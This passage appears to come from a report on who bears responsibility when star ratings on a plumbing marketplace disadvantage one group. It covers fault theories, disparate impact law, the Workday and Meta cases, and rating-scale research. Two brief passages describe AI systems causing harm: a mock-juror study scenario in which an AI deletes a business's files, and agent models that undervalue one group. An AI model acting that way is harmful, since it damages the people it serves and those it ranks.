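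The marketplace could pay group B's plumbers from a levy on bookings. If six plumbers earn £20,000 a month between them through the site, group B's three get about £7,200, when an equal share would be £10,000. The fund would owe them up to £2,800 a month, or 14 per cent of the value of all bookings, though it could deduct something for the hours they had free. That costs much more than changing the ranking, so compensation suits losses from before the firm could have acted. Because no plumber could show which jobs she had lost, the fund would have to pay by group average, which gives some people too much and others too little.

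A more serious objection is that a no-fault scheme gives firms a reason not to look for gaps in earnings. If the fund pays in any case, and a firm is at fault only once it knows about a gap, a firm that never checks keeps its good reputation and pays no more than a careful one. Insurers reduce a similar problem by charging careful customers less. The fund could likewise charge a lower levy to firms that let an outsider measure their gaps than to firms that refuse. But somebody would then have to decide how much measurement is enough, which brings back part of the question about fault.

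### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed another test that does not depend on fault. The loss should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party will then prevent accidents whenever prevention costs less than the harm. In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison.

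Suppose the shortfall costs group B's plumbers £100,000 a year. If customers spent two more minutes on each of 12,000 ratings, their extra time would be worth £6,000 at £15 an hour, and many would still not notice that they rate unevenly. A regulator could audit the site for £30,000, but the firm would still have to make the change. For £5,000, the firm could have an engineer treat close ratings as ties and check the effect, and this would remove most of the gap.

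The test therefore usually identifies the same party as List's conditions and Young's emphasis on power. It also addresses the problem of not looking, because a firm that must pay for the shortfall whether or not it has measured it saves nothing by staying ignorant and has a reason to measure early. A fund that spreads the cost over every booking gives the firm less reason to do so. Calabresi counted both preventing losses and spreading them as goals, and here they conflict.

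The test can also give results that the moral views would reject. Suppose group B's plumbers could close most of the gap by reminding every satisfied customer that four stars will cost them work. The reminder takes a few seconds per job, so the plumbers might be the cheapest cost avoiders, and they would then bear the loss. Young also thinks people who suffer an injustice have a part in ending it, but she does not conclude that they should bear its cost. A customer who gives group B's plumbers lower ratings out of contempt, meanwhile, owes nothing under the test, because he could not have prevented much of the shortfall.

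Another difficulty is that group A gains most of what group B loses. Someone who adds up the gains and losses will therefore find little to prevent, apart from effects such as good plumbers leaving the trade and customers waiting longer for the plumbers at the top of the list. Kagan's argument about expected harm has the same difficulty, because the rival who moves up a place gains the work that our plumber loses. To use either argument here, we must first decide that an unfair loss to one group is not cancelled by a windfall to another. Neither calculation can establish this, because it is a judgement about fairness.

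### A checklist for each party

A reviewer who has to reach a decision does not need to choose one theory, because much of the disagreement disappears once blame and repair are separate questions. Five facts about each party are relevant to both:

1. **Contribution.** Did the party's actions, or its failure to act, help to produce the gap?
2. **Knowledge.** Did it know about the gap, or have a ready means of finding out?
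3. **Power.** Could it change the outcome?
4. **Benefit.** Does it gain from the present arrangement?
5. **Cost of acting.** What would it have to give up to make a difference?

A party is to blame for a harm only if it contributed to the harm, knew or could easily have known about it, and could have acted differently without an unreasonable burden. A party has a duty to repair the harm only if it can do so without an unreasonable burden, but it need not have contributed to the harm. Whether a party benefited matters mainly when repair is expensive and someone has to pay for it. The causal shares measured earlier are evidence only about contribution.

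| | Customers | Ranking engineers | The firm | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | About 3 in 100 of group B's customers withhold a deserved star; many others book from the top | Wrote the sorting rule | Chose the rating form and the rule, and kept them | None directly, but it may have left the gap unmeasured |
| Knowledge before the firm measures the gap | Each knows only their own ratings | See average ratings, but perhaps not earnings by group | None at first, then a ready means of knowing | Can know from research that such gaps occur, but has no records |
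| Knowledge afterwards | Whatever the firm publishes | The result, if managers share it | The result | The result, if the firm reports it or has to |
| Power | Very little individually | Can propose and build a fix | Can change the rule | Can require measurement, if the law allows |
| Benefit | A quick choice of plumber | Very little | Commission, and customers who trust the list | None |
| Cost of acting | A moment's thought | Low, unless managers punish people who raise problems | Low | Moderate |

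The day the firm first measures the gap matters, and so does the earlier day when it first could have. A reviewer should therefore divide the time before measurement into the period when the firm could not have measured the gap and the period when it could have but did not.

| | Too few ratings to see the gap | Enough ratings, but nobody has looked | The firm has measured the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
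| Customers | To blame only for contempt or obvious carelessness | The same | The same, with a duty to take more care once the firm tells them |
| Ranking engineers | Should plan a check | Partly to blame if they saw the risk and said nothing | Should propose a fix; to blame if they hide the result or obstruct a repair |
| The firm | Not to blame, if it is preparing to measure | To blame for not looking | Must repair the gap; to blame for avoidable delay |
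| The regulator | Should say what it expects firms to measure | Should require the measurement | Should check the repair |

The firm's position changes most. In its first months it owes group B's plumbers preparation and perhaps compensation, but no apology. Later it is negligent, and once it has the result it is knowingly allowing the harm to continue. A few weeks spent testing a fix would not count as avoidable delay, because a hasty change might hurt other plumbers. A firm that decides not to measure because it fears what it will find should not be excused at all by its ignorance, since it already thought the gap likely enough to avoid looking.

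The engineers are the hardest to judge because their contribution is large, but they may lack both the earnings data and the authority to change the rule. An engineer who asked for the data, and whose manager refused, has probably done enough. The refusal counts against the firm and, on Porter and colleagues' view of institutions, against the manager in particular.

Measuring the gap does little to make customers more blameworthy. Even if the firm publishes the result, a customer learns that about 3 in 100 ratings of group B's plumbers are unfairly low, but not whether his own is among them. He can reasonably be expected to pause before giving four stars, but asking him to does not fulfil the firm's own duty.

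If customers use AI agents to choose plumbers, the reviewer should add the model's supplier as a fifth party. A supplier whose model undervalues group B contributes to the gap on every marketplace where agents use that model. The supplier may have no access to any marketplace's earnings records, but it can readily check for this bias by running the model on matched profiles before releasing it.

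## How courts and regulators assign liability

A court can order a firm to change a harmful rule without deciding that anyone was to blame for it. A rule that treats everyone alike can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group and the firm cannot justify it. American lawyers call this *disparate impact*, and European lawyers call it *indirect discrimination*.

### How the doctrine works

The American version comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held them unlawful regardless of the company's intent. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job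 discrimination. The European Union has a similar test but divides the burden of proof differently.

| Step | Title VII in the United States | EU equal-treatment law |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The claimant names a practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity | The claimant presents facts suggesting that a neutral rule puts the group at a particular disadvantage |
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity | The defendant shows that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim |
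| Less discriminatory alternative | The claimant shows that another practice would serve the employer with less harm, and that the employer refuses it | The defendant has to deal with this when proving that the rule is necessary |

Suppose group B's plumbers could bring such a claim against the marketplace. They show that they get 55 per cent as much attention as group A's plumbers, and that sorting by average rating causes the difference. The firm replies that customers want the best plumbers first, which is a legitimate aim. It could probably justify ranking a plumber with 4.9 above one with 4.2. Ranking 4.90 above 4.87 is harder to defend, because the firm's own records of return visits show equally good work. Even if the firm justified its ranking, the plumbers could propose that it treat close ratings as ties. Under the American test, they would have to find that alternative themselves,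 which is difficult without access to the firm's data.

A claimant can name a practice even when the harm comes from a combination, because a practice can cause a disparity without being its only cause. The sorting rule meets the requirement because attention evens out when the firm shuffles the list. Title VII also lets a claimant challenge a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts for analysis. A balanced overall result does not excuse a faulty step in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a written test had disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the state had then promoted enough of the Black employees who passed to even out the result. The Supreme Court still allowed the employees who had failed the test to sue.

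Coverage is a bigger obstacle for the plumbers. Title VII protects employees and job applicants, but most plumbers on such a site would be self-employed. A separate federal law forbids race discrimination in contracts of all kinds, but only if it is intentional. EU law on race and sex discrimination also covers access to self-employment, so group B would probably have a better claim in the EU.

### Why the law dispenses with intent, and the case against

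A claim of intentional discrimination against the marketplace would almost certainly fail, since the firm does not use group as an input and does not want the gap. Measuring the gap would not change this, because American courts do not treat awareness of a policy's harmful effects as an intention to cause them. A firm that knows about the gap and does nothing may be morally to blame without having intentionally discriminated under the law. Disparate impact claims do not require proof of intent, and their remedies are correspondingly limited. Under Title VII, a court hearing such a claim can order the employer to change the practice and pay lost wages, but cannot award compensatory or punitive damages.

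Critics object that disparate impact doctrine treats unequal results as a wrong even when the rules are fair. Groups differ in age, schooling and where they live, so fair rules often produce unequal results, and the employer then has to pay to prove its innocence. Critics also worry that employers may protect themselves by hiring to balance the numbers, which is itself discrimination by group. This worry has some basis in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters did well on it, and the mostly white firefighters who had passed sued and won. Justice Scalia added that the Supreme Court would eventually have to decide whether the doctrine is compatible with the Constitution's equal protection guarantee.

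This objection is more serious for some remedies than for others. Treating 4.87 and 4.90 as a tie doesn't take anyone's group into account, and it helps any plumber with a slightly lower average. Adding 0.03 to every group B plumber's rating would raise the problem Scalia had in mind. The firm needs to know people's groups to measure the gap, but it doesn't need that information to close it.

Other critics find the doctrine too weak. Barocas and Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that courts may accept a model as a business necessity just because it predicts the outcome the employer cares about, even if past prejudice shaped the data. The marketplace could make this defence if it defined success as bookings, since plumbers with higher ratings get more bookings, partly because the site ranks them higher. The defence would fail if a court required the firm to show that ratings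 predict the quality of repairs.

### A software company as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday, which employers use to collect and screen applications. He says they all failed. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. One employer's rejection of him proves very little, and only Workday's software was common to all the rejections.

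Federal law forbids discrimination by an employer and by "any agent" of an employer, and Workday argued that it was neither. In her 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, decided that Workday could be an agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers gave it their traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor whose software secretly rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer conceded that employers who did not know this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor counted as an agent.

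She also said that a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if an employer used the program to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over forty, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. For the same reason, an email service is not an agent when an employer uses it to send rejections.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged at most that Workday knew about its tools' effects. The disparate impact claims survived on the same facts. In an earlier case, *Liu v. Uber*, a driver had argued that Uber harmed non-white drivers by using passengers' star ratings to decide whom to drop. The court refused to infer a disparity from his termination alone. Lin thought Mobley's hundred rejections were more like a hundred qualified applicants all being rejected by one employer. This comparison is generous, because one person's applications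 rely on the same CV, including any faults in it. The comparison was enough at that stage, when a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true.

#### The age claim becomes collective

Mobley then asked to notify other people over forty so they could join his age discrimination claim. Workday objected that employers can switch its AI features on or off, that the features' effects on applicants might vary by employer, and that many of the applicants were unqualified. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed the notices. Lin reasoned that the central question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages people over forty, was common to everyone the system had scored or screened. Claimants did not have to show that they would have got the job, because the alleged injury was having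 to compete on unequal terms.

The group could be very large. Workday said that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications since September 2020. That figure counts applications, not people, and includes many that no AI feature scored. One AI feature labels an applicant's skills as a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match for the job, and Lin left the two sides to work out which labels amount to a refusal to recommend.

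Lin also postponed the question of why older applicants fare worse, if they do. The cause might be Workday's algorithm, the preferences it learns from each employer, or both. She held that the parties could settle this with evidence common to the whole group. Workday can later ask her to break up the group if the evidence shows that its system does not work uniformly.

#### What happened in 2026

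On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The ruling makes testing safer for firms, which might otherwise avoid it for fear of creating evidence. It also means a company can learn how its tool treats each group, while rejected applicants have to work out the pattern without those results.

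On 22 June Lin let claims under California's anti-discrimination law proceed even for applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she also held Workday directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, so claimants do not first have to prove a case against an employer. She allowed one claimant to argue that the software treats signs such as medical leave as stand-ins for disability. She dismissed another claimant's allegation of bias against Asian Americans because the claimants had not asked permission to add it.

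In early July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether the federal age discrimination law allows job applicants, as well as employees, to bring disparate impact claims. Two appeals courts in other regions have held that the law does not, so the claimants could win at trial and still lose the age claim on appeal. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

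### The control problem

The term "agent" is hard to apply to vendors of screening software, because in common law an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. An employer that buys the software cannot inspect its scoring rules or supervise it as it runs, so the vendor could argue that it is an independent contractor that no employer controls. This argument gets stronger as the software gets harder to understand.

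Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, distinguishes having a right to control from using it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law, treats a person as an agent even if the principal never uses its right of control or has no right to direct the agent's professional judgement. An employer can end Workday's contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit the results and overrule individual decisions, but it has handed over the moment-to-moment screening. Chang calls this "Functional Control Inversion" and finds it implicit in Lin's reasoning.

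The answer is only partly convincing. Any customer can end a contract, and a hotel's freedom to change laundry services does not make its current one its agent. Being able to switch a feature off lets an employer control whether the software screens people, but not how. The right to reconfigure the software and overrule it is better evidence of control. Workday may have weakened its own position here by stressing, in order to resist the collective claim, that customers can enable, disable, use or ignore its features. The more freedom employers have to do so, the easier it is to say that Workday acts under their control.

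Chang would draw the line by how much weight the software has in the decision:

- A vendor whose software rejects applicants before any person sees them is an agent.
- A vendor that supplies a searchable database without scores is not.
- A vendor that only recommends is an agent if recruiters almost never depart from the recommendations.
- A publisher of a freely downloadable model is not an agent of an employer that installs it, since the employer has not delegated anything to the publisher.

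The rule on recommendations will probably cause the most trouble, because whether recruiters rubber-stamp a score varies between employers and may change from month to month. At least one group of applicants has avoided the issue by suing under laws on credit and background reports. They filed their suit in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters.

Chang also considers the complaint that such liability would cripple the software industry. He replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced similar liability for decades, and that vendors already negotiate with employers over who pays if a claim succeeds. This is a fair reply for a company like Workday, which has more than 10,000 customers, but it is less reassuring for a small vendor, which may have to accept whatever terms a large employer offers.

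### Three decisions on Meta's advertisements

In Europe, equality bodies have applied the doctrine of indirect discrimination to the delivery of job ads, which Meta's software can skew even when an employer asks to reach everyone. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had committed indirect sex discrimination by showing job ads on Facebook according to gender stereotypes. It held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for this effect and adjust it. On 10 October 2025 the French Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority that handles discrimination complaints, also found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's job ads. Neither decision is binding, and Meta rejected the French one.

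The Dutch reasoning is still important for harms that nobody intends. Because it imposes a duty to monitor, ignorance is itself a breach, and a firm cannot escape liability by never comparing outcomes between groups. Under American disparate impact law, a firm that has not made the comparison can also be liable, but only if a claimant proves the effect.

In the American case, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, alleges that Meta's software steers ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and ads for public universities disproportionately to white users. According to the complaint, Meta and its advertisers choose a target audience together, but Meta alone decides who in that audience sees each ad. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia let the whole case proceed in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* of 24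 July 2025. She found that the complaint identified a specific practice, the use of the delivery algorithm, and linked it to a racial disparity.

Meta also relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. The Williams court held that the law covers only harms that originate in other people's content. The alleged harm came from Meta's decision about whom to show the ads to, not from anything wrong with the ads themselves. Section 230 therefore did not protect Meta, even though the company would have had nothing to steer without the ads.

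A marketplace that ranks plumbers by customers' ratings would have a somewhat better defence, because part of group B's loss comes from other people's content, the ratings that some customers unfairly lowered. The plumbers would reply that a lowered rating hurts nobody until the firm sorts by it. Williams's reasoning does not settle which description a court should prefer, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow her.

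The second part of the complaint does not depend on proving disparate impact. The District's consumer law bars companies from misleading people about their services, and a claimant need not show that the company meant to mislead or that anyone was actually misled. The Equal Rights Center says that Meta told users it chose ads for their relevance and value while choosing them partly by race. If the marketplace promised customers "the best plumbers first", it might face the same charge from those customers, but not from the workers who lose the jobs, because the law protects consumers.

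### The American retreat from disparate impact

While these cases were under way, the federal government turned against the doctrine. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, took its guidance on AI in hiring off its website. In April, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules, and on 10 December the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. In January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its own disparate-impact regulations.

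An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the consequences differ from one field to another.

| Field | What the doctrine rests on | Effect of the retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The text of Title VII | Private claims continue without the EEOC's help |
| Housing | A 2015 Supreme Court reading of the Fair Housing Act | Private claims continue unless the Court changes its mind |
| Credit | Regulations and lower courts, with no Supreme Court ruling | Claims are exposed, since some courts have only assumed that the law allows them |
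| Bodies receiving federal money | Regulations, which individuals could not enforce in court | Little federal protection remains without proof of intent |

In Mobley's case, Workday argued that the age claim for job applicants had depended on judges deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, which the Supreme Court told them to stop doing in *Loper Bright* (2024). Lin disagreed. Chang similarly argues that agents' liability comes from the words of Title VII and the common law, so removing a web page of guidance does not affect it. This seems right about the law, but it does not replace an enforcement agency.

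The practical loss may be smaller than the announcements suggest. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had not brought a case over an employer's use of AI, though it had filed a brief supporting Mobley. But private claimants then have to do all the enforcement, and they vary in skill and money. Law360 reports that in January 2026 Lin told Mobley's lawyers the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

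Some states have moved in the opposite direction. California's regulations of October 2025 define an employer's agent to include anyone who carries out a traditional employer's function, even through an automated system. The agreement between this text, Lin's orders and the claimants' latest complaint is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang suggests, because California finalised its text after Lin's order and the claimants wrote their complaint with both available. The agreement does mean that companies that build hiring software in California face liability as employers' agents, whatever federal agencies do.

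### What the new European rules reach

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It would not help group B's plumbers, because it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and the legislators stated in its preamble that discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves trigger liability.

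The EU's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. It classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to target job ads, filter applications or allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. Providers must check their training data for bias. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its later inputs, a loop that can widen a gap in a ranking. These duties have not started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even then, a fixed rule that sorts plumbers by average rating may be too simple to count as AI under the Act, so a firm could avoid the duties by using simpler software with the same effect.

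Indirect discrimination law therefore remains the main European remedy for a harm like group B's. It already applies, whether or not the ranking uses AI.

### How ordinary people divide the fault

Courts that award damages for accidents often divide fault by percentages, and in the United States juries usually set them. A jury cannot assign a share to an AI system because it is not a legal person, but jurors may still blame it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines where that blame goes. In the study, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors, each judging two of four accidents. In one, criminals used AI to clone a voice and fake a kidnapping. In another, an AI system deleted a business's files. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company deploying it and the AI itself. The developer had no separate share because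 the researchers assumed that developers and deployers would settle their shares by contract.

About 36 per cent of the jurors who passed the attention checks gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so more often when the deployer had helped to cause the harm (40 per cent of judgements on a leaked manuscript and 37 per cent on the deleted files) than when it had not (16 per cent on the kidnapping and 10 per cent on a harmful diet plan). People who thought everyday AI systems had minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

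Three jurors began with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript. The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

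The first juror moved all of the AI's share to the deployer. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion, and the third took fault from the deployer and added most of it to the victim. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced compensation by the victim's own share, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first juror's allocation and $75,000 under the third's.

Of the 97 judgements that blamed the AI, 71 (73 per cent) moved some of its share of the fault to the victim or the user. This figure depends on the assumption that the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share, a moral position that the researchers adopt only for comparison. When nobody can collect a share, American courts commonly divide it among the remaining parties in proportion to their own shares, as the second juror did. By that standard the tendency remains but is modest, with fault shifting to the victim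 or user in 26 of 95 judgements (27 per cent), and to the victim in only 13.

The study also tested whether jurors adjust their findings when they learn the financial consequences. Some American states award victims nothing if they bear any fault, and some do so if they bear half. Others apply *joint and several liability*, which makes a defendant with even a small share of the fault pay the whole award. Among judgements by jurors who had learned of such a rule, 3.9 per cent crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 2.3 per cent among the rest. Almost all the crossings after learning of a rule favoured the victim. In one, the victim's share of the fault fell from 50 to 49 per cent. The jurors who explained themselves cited the facts, not the money.

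Nguyen and colleagues conclude that careless deployers and users of generative AI should be jointly and severally liable, since jurors seem unlikely to invent fault to make a rich defendant pay. The experiment had 199 participants, who answered online without deliberating, so it can show that a large effect is unlikely but cannot rule out a small one. Its cases were also accidents, so it does not show how jurors would judge a pattern like group B's, where no single event stands out.

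Joint liability would matter a great deal on the marketplace, where most of the people who withheld a star cannot be identified. If a jury put 60 per cent of a £100,000 loss on the firm and 40 per cent on customers, the plumbers would recover £60,000 from the firm under separate liability and the full £100,000 under joint liability. Under joint liability, the firm would pay for its customers' prejudice as well as its own neglect. Colorado has chosen separate liability for decisions that automated systems materially influence. Its 2026 law divides fault in state discrimination claims between developers and deployers according to their relative shares.

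## Choosing a change to the system

When a court strikes down a rule, the firm still has to find a better one. The marketplace could change the rating scale, how much each rating reveals, which plumbers appear in search results, or how freely customers can choose among them. Each change suits a different cause of the gap, and a change that closes the gap on one platform can prolong it on another.

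### Fewer points on the rating scale

The best evidence on rating forms comes from a company much like the plumbers' marketplace. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles examined 100,759 jobs and 69,971 ratings from a service that matches householders in the United States and Canada with repair workers. White workers got top marks 86.9 per cent of the time and non-white workers 83.4 per cent, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour*, and their averages were 4.79 and 4.72 stars respectively. The company used each worker's average to set their share of the revenue from later jobs. Non-white workers ended up with 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned.

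The company then replaced the stars, without advance notice, with a thumbs up or thumbs down for whether the customer would use the worker again. Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* reports positive rating rates after the change of 95.9 per cent for white workers and 95.4 per cent for others. Among workers who joined after the switch, the two groups earned the same for the same job.

Botelho and colleagues had expected this. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism* explains that a five-star scale lets customers mark someone down slightly and still feel they have given a good rating. With only two options, they would have to rate good work as bad, which few will do.

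Because the switch was sudden, neither customers nor workers could prepare for it. Any other cause would have had to arrive at about the same time and affect the two groups differently. Part of the change arose because almost everybody gets the top mark under the thumbs, which leaves little room for a gap of any kind. But the gap also shrank in relative terms. Under the stars, non-white workers missed the top mark 27 per cent more often than white workers (16.6 against 13.1 per cent of ratings), and under the thumbs only 12 per cent more often (4.6 against 4.1).

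A coarse scale would also hide a small but real difference in quality, so the researchers ran online experiments in which people rated equivalent work by workers of different races. According to *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the team's own summary, participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale. Such beliefs had less influence on a thumbs scale, and also on the five-star scale when the researchers told participants to judge only whether the work was good or bad. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, DeCelles calls this last result the most interesting discovery, because it means that how people judge matters as well as the number of points on the scale. A firm might therefore get some of the benefit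 by rewording its question. However, the experiments used artificial scenarios, and the study covered only male workers.

Replacing star ratings with thumbs up or down suits a gap that arises when satisfied customers rate workers. It does not help a worker whom customers will not book, or stop a customer from calling good work bad. That customer's thumbs down does more damage than a four-star rating did, because negative ratings are rarer.

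Replacing star ratings with a yes-or-no rating also loses some detail. Suppose customers approve of one plumber's work 96 per cent of the time and of another's 92 per cent. After 50 jobs each, the weaker plumber's record will be at least as good as the stronger one's about one time in four. Botelho and colleagues reply that the detail in star ratings is mostly illusory, since about 85 per cent of customers already gave five stars. If a firm needs more detail, they suggest asking several specific yes-or-no questions. DeCelles also suggests collecting fuller comments that have no effect on pay.

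The company's pay rule also contributed, since it turned a difference of 0.07 of a star into a 9 per cent difference in income. The company could have kept the stars and stopped varying pay over such small differences, much as the marketplace could treat close ratings as ties. The natural experiment cannot show how well that would have worked, because the change of scale also replaced the old averages.

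### More information in each rating

Evidence from the ride-sharing platform BlaBlaCar seems to favour more detailed ratings. Lambin and Palikot built a model of the platform in which a rating reflects the driver's quality and effort plus a random error. They estimate the *precision* of ratings, which is 1 divided by the variance of that error, at 2.74, so a typical error is about 0.6 of a star. They then simulated ratings that reveal more or less about a driver, using precisions of 9 and 1, which correspond to errors of about 0.33 and 1 star. At a precision of 9, one review gives as much information as about 3.3 current reviews.

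| Simulation | Gap in newcomers' expected profit | Change in minority newcomers' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings as they are | €32.7 | – |
| Sharper ratings (precision 9) | €26.0 | +79% |
| Noisier ratings (precision 1) | €39.1 | −52% |
| Correct beliefs from the start | €16.9 | +5% |

More precise ratings help because passengers give each one more weight. A minority driver's first review now accounts for about 13 per cent of what passengers believe about that driver, and the rest comes from their initial expectation. If ratings had a precision of 9, the first review would account for 32 per cent, so passengers who start out too pessimistic would correct themselves sooner.

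Part of this improvement would come from extra effort by the drivers. Minority newcomers would put in 79 per cent more effort, because each review would count for more, but their expected profit would rise by only 2.5 per cent, or about €6. If passengers had correct beliefs from the start, minority newcomers would gain more than twice as much for hardly any extra effort. The simulation does not show how a platform could correct those beliefs, but it might help to display the average first rating of all new drivers, which was above 4.9 on BlaBlaCar.

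It is also unclear whether a platform could reach a precision of 9. BlaBlaCar used an up-or-down rating until 2014, then five stars, and in 2016 it relabelled the stars, changing "Extraordinary" to "Perfect" and "Excellent" to "Very good". Lambin and Palikot checked how well a single rating under each form predicted the tone of the driver's next ten written reviews. The up-or-down form explained 0.5 per cent of the variation, the first five-star form 2.1 per cent and the relabelled form 3.7 per cent. Under the first five-star form, about 93 per cent of ratings had gone to two labels with nearly the same meaning, so changing the wording made the ratings considerably more useful at almost no cost. But the paper gives the older system as its reason for choosing 9 as the sharper setting, although its own test found the older forms less informative. The €26.0 figure therefore describes a hypothetical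 form, not one BlaBlaCar has used.

### When to prefer stars and when to prefer thumbs

Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings removed the gap between groups at the repair company, but they were the least informative ratings BlaBlaCar ever used. Both findings can hold because the bias arose in different places. BlaBlaCar's passengers expected too little of minority newcomers and then rated them almost the same as others, so more informative ratings would have corrected the expectation faster. The repair company's customers rated the groups unevenly, and more precise ratings would not have corrected that.

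A small calculation shows how much each problem matters at different stages of a career. Suppose customers expect group B's plumbers to be worse than they are by *P* stars, and this belief carries as much weight as *m* reviews. Suppose also that ratings understate group B's work by *b* stars. After *n* reviews, customers who take the ratings at face value underestimate a group B plumber by

gap = (*m* × *P* + *n* × *b*) / (*m* + *n*)

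By Lambin and Palikot's estimates, passengers' beliefs about minority drivers have as much weight as about seven star ratings. If a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries a quarter as much information as a star rating, those beliefs have as much weight as about 28 thumbs. The table sets *b* to 0.07 for stars, the value at the repair company, and to zero for thumbs.

| Customers' error about group B, in stars | No reviews | 10 reviews | 50 reviews | 300 reviews |
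|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low expectations (*P* = 1) and fair ratings, with stars | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| The same, with thumbs | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Correct expectations (*P* = 0) and uneven ratings, with stars | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| The same, with thumbs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both problems exist, the errors add up. Stars are then better until a plumber has about 270 reviews, and thumbs are better after that. An error of 0.07 would barely influence a customer choosing between two plumbers, but it matters a great deal when software sorts or sets pay by average rating. A platform that ranks by tiny differences therefore has a stronger reason to use thumbs than one like BlaBlaCar, which lists drivers by departure time.

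A form with several yes-or-no questions might combine the advantages, because each review would provide more information and reviewers couldn't give a grudging rating of four. Neither research team tested such a form on a live platform.

### Reserved places in the search results

A platform that cannot remove the bias from its ratings can try to offset it when it decides whom to show. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, simulated a platform with 40 service providers, half of them from a marginalised group. Each transaction has four steps:

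1. The platform shows a customer a list of providers. It guarantees a minimum number of places to providers with a good rating, and can reserve some of those for the marginalised group.
2. The customer, who cannot see anyone's group, picks from the list at random but is less likely to pick someone with a bad rating.
3. The provider either makes an effort, which costs 1 out of revenue of 1.2, or does not.
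4. The customer's report sets the provider's rating until the next job. Effort earns a good rating, except that marginalised providers who made the effort get a bad one with a certain probability, the *rating bias*.

Providers occasionally compare earnings with others in their own group and tend to copy whoever earns more, so effort spreads only if it increases earnings.

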